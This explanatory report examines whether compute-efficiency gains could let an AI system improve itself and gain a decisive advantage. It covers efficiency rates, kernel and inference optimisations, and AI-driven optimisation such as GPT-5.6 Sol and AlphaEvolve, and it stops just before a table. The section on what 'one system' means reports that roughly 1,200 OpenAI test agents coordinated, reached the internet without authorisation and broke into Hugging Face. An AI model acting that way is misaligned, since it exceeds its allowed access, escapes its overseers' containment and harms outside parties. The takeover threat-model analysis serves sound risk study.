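# Whether gains in compute efficiency could let one AI system improve itself and gain disproportionate power

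## The question and the terms it needs

Compute efficiency is the amount of useful work an artificial intelligence (AI) system gets out of a given amount of computing. It has risen quickly for years as engineers have found better algorithms, better training data and better ways of running the same chips. AI systems now do part of that engineering, which has revived an old worry about a self-improvement loop. A system could make itself more efficient, then use the computing it saves to improve itself further. If this repeated, whoever controls the system, or the system itself if nobody does, could become far more capable than anyone else.

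Suppose a data centre spends 80 percent of its capacity, meaning all the computing it can direct at a given time, on answering customers' requests and 20 percent on research into better AI. If its software becomes ten times more efficient, the centre can do ten times the work with the same chips and electricity bill, and the same customers need only 8 percent of its capacity. The company could sign up more customers, rent out the spare chips or cut its bill. If it put all the remaining capacity into research instead, research would grow 46-fold, from 20 units of work a day to 920. Even if it kept research at a fifth of capacity, it would do ten times as much research as before. The *self-improvement share* is the fraction of capacity that goes into making a system or its successors more capable or more efficient. People set this share at present, but that could change if AI agents came to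 schedule the centre's work.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent statement of the worry. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The group defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. In a *software intelligence explosion*, progress keeps accelerating while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Chan and colleagues think the evidence for such an explosion is preliminary, but strong enough that governments should prepare.

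### The chain of claims

In its full form the worry needs six things to be true:

1. Efficiency rises a great deal, by factors of ten or a hundred.
2. AI systems produce the gains, so that progress no longer waits for human researchers.
3. The gains compound, with each one speeding up the next.
4. The gains stay with one system for long enough to matter, while rivals fail to copy or rediscover them.
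5. The freed capacity goes to self-improvement, because people direct it there or because the system does.
6. Capability becomes power, up to a *decisive advantage*: a lead large enough for its holder to override all rivals and checks.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Compounding, in particular, is easy to assume without noticing. Hall (2007), in *Self-Improving AI*, imagined people building a machine that is their intellectual equal. That machine could then build another equal, since its makers did, but it doesn't follow that either the people or the machine could keep building better minds without limit.

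A system can also improve its own inputs and gain almost nothing. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates this with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 percent of its work time, so it makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, a difference too small to notice. This feedback would become strong only if the product did most of the company's work, which is roughly what AI companies now hope for from coding and research agents.

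Greater capability also might not lead to disproportionate power. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.

The six claims are not independent, so the chance that all of them hold can't be found by multiplying their separate probabilities. If each were 80 percent likely, multiplying would give only about a quarter. But gains that compound quickly leave rivals less time to catch up, so the third claim makes the fourth more likely. Much of the danger would also remain if some of the claims were false. If human engineers found a hundredfold gain and their employer kept it secret, no AI system would have improved itself, yet the employer would have the same lead as if one had.

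### Chips, operations and three uses of compute

AI chips do arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. *Compute* can mean a quantity of these operations, such as the total a training run uses, or a rate of operations per unit of time, such as a data centre supplies. *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out this distinction. People also use the word for the chips themselves. The common yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the numerical precision usual in training. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier.

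Developers use compute in three ways. *Training compute* creates a model by processing enormous amounts of text and practice problems and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its answers. *Inference compute* runs the finished model when someone gives it a question or task. *Experimental compute* tests research ideas, often on small models, before developers risk a large run on them. The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes why experimental compute matters so much for self-improvement. Software improves when people or AI systems think of changes and then test them, so a shortage of either ideas or chips holds back progress. An AI system that produced a thousand times more ideas would still need chips to test them.

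Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of this paid for the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. For two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs accounted for about 12 and 23 percent of this spending, respectively. These estimates have wide margins and are based on spending rather than the number of computing operations.

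Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Its stock-market filing showed that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If an efficiency gain applied equally to everything Anthropic does, most of the freed capacity would therefore be in research, even if no manager changed the split.

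The three uses overlap when an AI agent writes code for the next model, because the agent consumes inference compute but the work is research. Anyone estimating the self-improvement share has to choose where to count that compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. The company first estimated that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, and safety work about 6 percent, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The self-improvement share must be a good deal larger than 12 percent of research compute, because experiments that human researchers order also make the next model better.

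### Effective compute, and the difference between cheaper and better

If a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same result, it can either use less compute or use the same amount and get a better result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines *effective compute* for training as physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, which puts both possibilities on one scale.

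Suppose a developer has enough compute for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a new method reaches the old level of capability with a quarter of the operations. If the developer still uses all 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it gets the model that the old method would have produced with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If it also triples its chips, its effective compute is 12 times what it was. Applying the same multiplier to every run is a simplification, since some methods save more in large runs than in small ones. But the example shows why a developer may treat better software and more chips as substitutes, and why a limit on chips alone doesn't restrict the growth that comes from better software.

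Doing a known task more cheaply is different from doing a task that was out of reach, but people often confuse the two. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, offers a way to distinguish them by plotting a model's score on a test against the money spent running it. If *s*(*x*) is the score at expenditure *x*, the cost of a target score *y* is *s*⁻¹(*y*), the smallest expenditure that reaches it. If the curve flattens out below the target, no amount of money is enough, so the target has no finite cost.

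More efficient inference lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, but it doesn't raise the maximum performance the model can reach. A tenfold gain lets a data centre answer ten times as many questions of the sort its model could already answer. It helps with harder questions only if the model still improves with more compute per question, or if the developer uses the freed chips to train a better model. The self-improvement argument relies on turning efficiency gains into greater capability.

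Efficiency gains in running AI systems are easy to find. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth in compute capacity therefore leaves a factor of about 1.8 unexplained. Better software could explain it, though chips better suited to this kind of work might also have contributed.

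### What "one system" can mean

The phrase "one system" has at least three meanings in this debate, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

"One AI system" can mean a single model, one particular set of weights. In this sense hardly anything improves itself, because a developer trains a successor with different weights. The old model helps by writing code, producing training data or checking results. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the "self" is. Writers usually define *self-improvement* loosely, as any contribution by an AI system to making itself or its successors better, whether or not people direct the work.

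"One AI system" can also mean many copies of a model running at once. Efficiency matters most directly in this case, because a model that needs a tenth of the compute can run ten times as many copies on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems matched expert researchers using the compute it takes to run them today, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Salvaggio doubts that adding copies alone would achieve much, because copies with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas.

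Whether the copies would act as one is a separate question. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So copies can pool their efforts without anyone planning it, at least for a while and on a shared task.

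Finally, "one system" can mean the organisation that runs the models, a company or a state. Organisations are what hold power in the ordinary sense, and a company could gain a decisive advantage with models that never acted against instructions. However, a company may have less control over its computing than it appears to. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

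If a company with a tenth of the world's AI compute found a tenfold gain in efficiency and kept it secret, its effective compute would equal what the whole world had before the discovery, slightly more than all its rivals combined. Once the method leaked, its rivals' effective compute would also rise tenfold, and the company's share would return to a tenth.

### Where the idea came from

Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) records that in 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and take control, and that the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with him, sketched a mechanism in 1959. Good's best-known version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities,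 so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). That forecast was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on the date. It does have the gap that Hall pointed out, and it leaves open how much computing each round of redesign would take.

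Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), a writer on AI risk, took credit for the term "seed AI" in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message sent that November. He explained it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches "the limits of available hardware" or becomes clever enough to build new infrastructure quickly, by which he meant nanotechnology. Compute efficiency determines how far the AI can improve before it reaches the hardware limit. Today's models fit this description only in part. Their abilities are mostly in billions of trained weights, which nobody can revise line by line like a program, so improving them requires training runs and experiments that themselves use compute.

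Bostrom asked how much computing hardware might already be available when the software arrived. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a *hardware overhang* as already having enough machines to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software for them. If the first human-level program needed a thousand chips and a million were available, a thousand copies could be running within days. The idea is older than Bostrom's book. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in a talk, summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that an early intelligence explosion would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. The term appears in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser presented the idea to general readers in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) as a route to a sudden transfer of control, separate from recursive self-improvement.

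One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that developers would probably have used up any overhang on the way to human-level AI, and that an overhang is in any case a one-off. The first point has held up well for idle chips, since the leading developers are spending tens of billions of dollars on more computing, which they would hardly do if cheap machines stood unused. But Denain and Wu assume that a typical training run gets only 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed, so even busy chips have unused capacity. The gain from using it is limited, because going from 35 to 100 percent would not quite triple the output and could happen only once. Gains from better algorithms are harder to bound, because they come from reducing the number of operations a task needs, and a chip's peak speed puts no limit on that.

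## How computing for AI becomes more efficient, and how fast

Engineers can reduce the computing that AI needs by keeping chips busy, writing faster low-level programs, avoiding repeated work when a model answers questions, finding better training methods and choosing better training data. They can calculate the most they could gain from busier chips and faster low-level programs. Better training methods and data have produced far larger gains, and nobody knows the limit of those gains.

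### Chips and the programs that run on them

A chip in a data centre loses output in two ways. It can sit idle because a job has crashed, it is waiting for results from other chips, or nobody has scheduled work for it. It can also run below full speed while busy, usually because data arrives from memory more slowly than the chip can process it. A chip that is busy 80 percent of the time, and averages 40 percent of its peak speed while busy, delivers 32 percent of its advertised output. Eliminating all idle time would raise that output by only a quarter.

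How fast a chip works while it is busy depends mostly on *kernels*, the low-level programs that each carry out a single step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A well-known example is FlashAttention, which speeds up the step in which a model relates each word to the words before it. The ordinary method writes a large table of intermediate results to the chip's main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fastest memory, so it never stores the whole table. It does about the same amount of arithmetic but saves time by moving less data to and from main memory.

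Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a kernel already at 50 percent efficiency can at most double in speed. They also model jobs that combine several kinds of work whose running times add up. If attention takes a fifth of the time in a training run, even an infinitely fast attention kernel shortens the run by only a fifth, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

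Developers can raise the chip's limit a little by storing numbers less precisely, in 8 bits instead of 16, because chips process shorter numbers faster. The gain has usually been twofold. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), puts it at 4.4-fold on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. But developers can't keep halving the number of bits, because coarse rounding eventually makes the model worse.

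This kind of engineering can look like no progress from the outside. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how much work it takes just to keep chips equally busy as they get faster and as developers spread each training run over more of them. A company might reach the same percentage of its chips' peak speed every year while its training runs grow enormously. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the same engineers could work on raising that percentage instead, though only up to a limit.

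### Running a finished model

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Without *caching*, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. To write 1,000 tokens, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or about 500,000 tokens. Caching stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model processes only 1,000. Commercial services already use caching, so they can't gain that saving again.

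They can still save more by keeping the cache between requests. A coding agent that takes a hundred steps on one project may need the same files at every step, and the service can store the results of the first reading. If rereading makes up 80 percent of the work, caching can make the agent at most five times cheaper to run, because the other 20 percent of the work is new.

*Speculative decoding* exploits the time that chips spend fetching a model's weights from memory. Once the chip has loaded the weights, checking five tokens can take little longer than producing one. A small, cheap model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the output has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had worked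 alone. Suppose it accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the small model drafts *k* tokens. The average number of tokens per pass is then

1 + *a* + *a*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sup>*k*</sup> = (1 − *a*<sup>*k*+1</sup>) / (1 − *a*).

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this is about 3.4. Longer drafts can't raise it above 5, and the small model's own running time reduces the benefit. The method saves time but not operations, since the large model processes tokens that it then rejects. A service that already keeps its chips busy by handling many users at once therefore gains less.

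Replacing the model with a smaller one that does the same job can save much more. In *distillation*, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 40 percent fewer weights and 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the original. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an ability only after someone has trained a model that has it.

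### Training methods and data

Training methods include the model's internal design, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the balance between the model's size and the amount of text it learns from. One way to track progress in these methods is to measure how much training it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, and far more than any kernel could provide.

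Developers have already made some of the easiest efficiency gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists two that they can make only once: removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and training data.

Better data also reduces the training a model needs. Patel and Han tried to measure this effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). *Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They took published recipes for building and training a model, and public collections of text, from the years 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two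 gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of 10<sup>26</sup>, and they doubt that the split holds for large models. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text. If developers filter a large model's text too strictly, they have to train on the same text many times, which works less well. Many of the recipes also kept large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which let developers use more compute, but the experiment couldn't measure this benefit.

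Comparisons with older models also suggest that published algorithms explain only part of the differences in efficiency. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares Gopher, a family of models from 2021, with two families from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with about a tenth of the compute, even though its makers used an older and less efficient rule for choosing model size. The Gopher paper doesn't obviously explain the difference, but better data and know-how that nobody wrote down are both plausible causes. The newer models were less efficient, which is a problem for any method that treats efficiency as a function of the date.

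How much more efficiency developers can gain from better data depends largely on *synthetic data*, which is text and practice problems that AI systems produce. There is a limit to how well developers can filter the existing internet. If synthetic text can replace new human text, the gains could continue for much longer, but Patel and Han didn't test that.

After pretraining, *post-training* teaches a model to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Much of it is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first models with this kind of reasoning training became roughly 10 times as efficient on science and mathematics tests. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how fast open reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, improved when the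 quality of the underlying pretrained model stayed the same. Under that condition, their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as those of the best open models. So around half of the recent progress in open models may come from outside pretraining, though Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models.

### Measured rates

Researchers have two main ways to estimate how fast training becomes more efficient. One is to choose a level of capability, find models that reached it at different dates, and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and date across many AI models. Both depend on guesses about compute, because companies rarely publish how much they use.

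The first method can go badly wrong when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell that much every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year. The second method usually assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, argued that this assumption could make one of the best-known estimates up to nine times too fast.

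Anson Ho collected the main estimates in his 2026 review for Epoch AI. They include two from teams he worked with, one from Whitfill and colleagues, and one from Aaron Scher.

| Estimate | Stage of training | Yearly gain in efficiency | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
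| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The threefold rate from 2024 is still the most quoted, but it describes an earlier period and leaves out post-training. Ho's tenfold rate is a personal best guess, and he says it might change from day to day. A simple comparison supports the lower part of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Training therefore seems to become several times more efficient each year, but the data don't show whether the gain is threefold or tenfold. Over three years, a threefold annual gain would multiply efficiency by 27, and a tenfold gain would multiply it by 1,000.

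Tadepalli uses an estimate of efficiency gains in running models by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They tracked how the price of getting a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell for open-weight models, and removed the part of the drop that came from better hardware. They estimated that the compute needed fell about 3.2-fold a year. The estimate covers few models and a short period, and prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits. Tadepalli combined this estimate with three based on training and arrived at about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 7.5.

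### Gains that appear only in large runs

A gain of tenfold a year would make training a million times more efficient in six years. To Ho, the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Part of the explanation could be better data, and part may be that some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

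In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about the size of the largest runs in their data, gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Almost all of it comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. The other improvements they studied had small effects that didn't grow with scale.

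On this account, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions came from a few inventions whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold a year for runs at the frontier. A developer whose training runs had stayed small would have seen much slower progress. This counts against the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips doesn't grow.

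The evidence is thin, though. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations and extrapolated across another five orders of magnitude. They took their figure for data improvements from earlier research and left out post-training. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before his review although training compute grew little, which is more easily explained by better data than by scale.

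Anthropic has since published information that supports this. Its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although Anthropic can't see their data.

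By current standards, 10<sup>26</sup> operations is not many. OpenAI could have completed a training run of that size in about two days using all the chips it had at the end of 2025, at 35 percent of their peak speed. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, as saying that Anthropic had told him its Sonnet 3.7 model was below 10<sup>26</sup> and that future models would be much bigger. Most of Anthropic's later models have stayed below that level, though they could have grown several-fold without crossing it. Nesov thinks the largest ones probably did cross it.

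Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Better algorithms come partly from experiments, which use compute, so algorithmic progress could depend heavily on total compute even when final training runs are small.

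OpenAI has published another kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives figures for the company's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted trend lines to these figures and found that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Either a sudden surge in efficiency or larger training runs would produce that pattern. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that's right, the average rate over the slow and fast periods together is a better guide to the future than the recent rate.

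### How far away the limits might be

The usual reason for expecting training to become far more efficient is that the human brain appears to learn with much less computation. Nobody knows how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain. Common estimates run from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, with 10<sup>15</sup> in the middle. A 30-year-old has lived about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so on the middle estimate everything that person knows took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to learn, a hundredth of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. On the lowest estimate the brain is 10,000 times as efficient as that run, and on the highest it has no advantage.

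The difference in data is clearer. By adulthood a person has heard and read perhaps a billion words, while developers train leading models on many trillions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a baby's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a training run has to produce much of the equivalent from scratch. Children also learn by seeing, touching and trying things out. And a language model knows far more law, chemistry and foreign vocabulary than any one person, so some of the extra compute goes into that breadth. Still, brains show that learning from little data is physically possible, though not whether anyone can do it on today's chips.

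If the middle estimate is right and efficiency keeps rising threefold a year, training would match the brain's efficiency in a little over four years. At tenfold a year, it would take two. Training could also become more efficient than the brain, which evolved under constraints that computers don't face, such as having to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts.

### Multiplying the gains

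Gains in different layers multiply when each applies to the whole of the same job. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies three factors to estimate overall progress. The physical compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms add a factor of 3, and post-training adds another 3. The product is about 40, which the paper gives as more than 30. But the post-training factor is an informal estimate by Anthropic. And if better algorithms help more in larger runs, the algorithms factor already includes some of the benefit of growing compute and would shrink if compute stopped growing.

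A made-up developer shows what happens with a fixed number of chips. It uses half of them for training and half to serve customers, and in one year it makes these improvements:

| Improvement | Training | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Chips busy 90 percent of the time instead of 80 | 1.125× | 1.125× |
| Kernels at 50 percent of peak speed instead of 40 | 1.25× | 1.25× |
| Better training algorithms | 1.6× | – |
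| Better data | 1.5× | – |
| Caching | – | 1.2× |
| Speculative decoding | – | 1.5× |
| **Product** | **3.4×** | **2.5×** |

Suppose the developer's training run last year used 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The same chips now perform 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the same number of weeks. With the better algorithms and data, these are equivalent to 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> of last year's operations, which is the run's effective compute. None of the developer's jobs has become 6.1 times as efficient, the figure that multiplying all six improvements would give.

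Serving customers more efficiently can help training only if the developer moves the freed chips to training. Serving the same customers now takes 20 percent of the chips instead of 50, so training could use 80 percent. Its effective compute would then be 5.4 times last year's. Further savings would soon stop helping, because even if serving customers took no chips, training would have only twice its original half, a limit that does not apply to gains from better training methods.

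A better training method doesn't reduce the compute needed to run an existing model. The developer has to train a new model, and if it chooses a larger and more capable one, each answer may take more compute than before. It can instead train a smaller model for longer, which takes more compute at first but saves compute on every later answer. According to Patel and Han, leading developers do this, training models on up to 100 times as much text as would be best if only training compute mattered.

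In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a great many attempts before it can learn from them. Producing attempts is the same work as answering customers, so faster serving software also speeds up that part of training.

The distinction matters most for AI systems that do research. When a model needs less compute to run, a company can run more copies of it, so Tadepalli relies mainly on the estimate from GPQA Diamond. By that estimate, if a company kept its chips and its model's abilities fixed, its AI workforce would grow about 3.2-fold a year, even if the compute needed to train new models were falling tenfold.

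## AI systems that improve the efficiency of their own computing

AI companies now give their own models some of this engineering work. The fullest account of a model doing it is OpenAI's *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, worked on the software that OpenAI uses to run it. It used Codex, a program that lets a model read and edit files, run tests and act on the results.

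### GPT-5.6 Sol and its own running costs

OpenAI's staff set the goal of producing more tokens from the same hardware without making the answers worse, slower or less reliable. They had also prepared the model for part of the job by training it to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two programming languages for AI chips that OpenAI maintains.

One task was load balancing, or dividing requests among chips. Suppose two groups of chips can each handle 100 requests a second, and 160 arrive. If 110 go to the first group and 50 to the second, customers wait while half the second group sits idle. OpenAI has to avoid this when it divides requests among data centres, then among the copies of the model in each cluster of machines, then among the chips that run each copy. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed records of real traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked, tested new routing rules and kept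 adjusting them. OpenAI says this cut the cost of serving its models "dramatically" but gives no figure.

The model worked more independently on kernels. It looked for calculations that the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and it rewrote OpenAI's production kernels, autonomously by OpenAI's account. This rewriting and the model's other kernel work together lowered the total cost of serving by 20 percent.

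GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on its own draft model, the small model that guesses the next few tokens in speculative decoding. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure. It then started the training run, monitored it, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. In the earlier example, where the large model accepts 80 percent of drafted tokens and each draft has four, raising the acceptance rate to 87 percent would produce a gain of about this size. A perfect draft model would then add only another 29 percent.

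Finally, the model tuned the settings for each kind of workload, such as how many requests the chips process together and how they manage the cache. The best settings depend partly on the lengths of the questions and answers. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test, so the model was doing work that people had not been doing at all.

Rewritten kernels are hard to check because a correct one may not reproduce the old kernel's output exactly. Chips round their results after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A tester has to distinguish these harmless rounding differences from mistakes. OpenAI built a tool called FpSan to help validate the kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol writes. The company also checks that a change improves the whole system, since a kernel can do well on an isolated benchmark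 without making the service faster.

This work made GPT-5.6 Sol cheaper to run but didn't change its weights or make it more capable. Some of GPT-5.6's low cost also comes from changes that OpenAI doesn't credit to the model. OpenAI trained it to take a more direct path through each task, and designed the surrounding software to avoid repeated work, for instance by adding new messages only at the end of a conversation so that the cache stays valid. OpenAI doesn't report how much staff time and computing the model's optimisation work took, or what its engineers would have achieved without the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much sooner the gains came because an AI did the work.

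### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a program that uses Google's Gemini models to write code and keeps whatever works best. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in May 2025, Google had already been using the results across its data centres, hardware and software for a year.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's procedure. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve picks earlier candidates from its database and uses the language models to modify them. It then compiles the new versions, scores them with the evaluator, and adds the highest-scoring correct ones to the database. After many rounds, the code can be very different from the programmer's first version. The system keeps a varied set of programs, for example by evolving several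 populations separately, to avoid settling too early on variations of one idea.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rules that assign jobs to machines in its data centres. According to Google Cloud, the new rules recover an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which shortened the training by 1 percent. The kernel multiplies large tables of numbers by cutting them into tiles, and its speed depends on the tiling. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve received no details of the hardware. It found better tilings than human experts had, just by measuring how long each one took to run.

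The 23 percent speedup cut training time by only 1 percent because this kernel accounted for little of that time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 percent less time. If that saving amounts to 1 percent of the total, the kernel had been taking only about 5 percent of the training time, so no faster version could save more than that.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool in the design of Google's next AI chips, and that one circuit it proposed is going into them. It also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding what to remove from a full cache, which had previously taken people months of concentrated effort, and that it reduced the extra data that Spanner, Google's main database system, writes to storage by 20 percent. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training.

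Some outside companies gained more than Google did. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, sped up one class of models about fourfold. A likely reason is that Google's experts had already spent years optimizing its most important code, which left less for AlphaEvolve to improve. If so, companies at the frontier should gain less from this kind of search than companies whose code has had less attention.

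### How far such gains add up

A 20 percent cut in cost lets the same budget do 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as much work. Successive gains multiply, so it helps to express each one as a fraction of a doubling. A 1.25-fold gain is log<sub>2</sub> 1.25 = 0.32 of a doubling. The table converts the other published figures in the same way and shows how many successive gains of each size would make a tenfold improvement.

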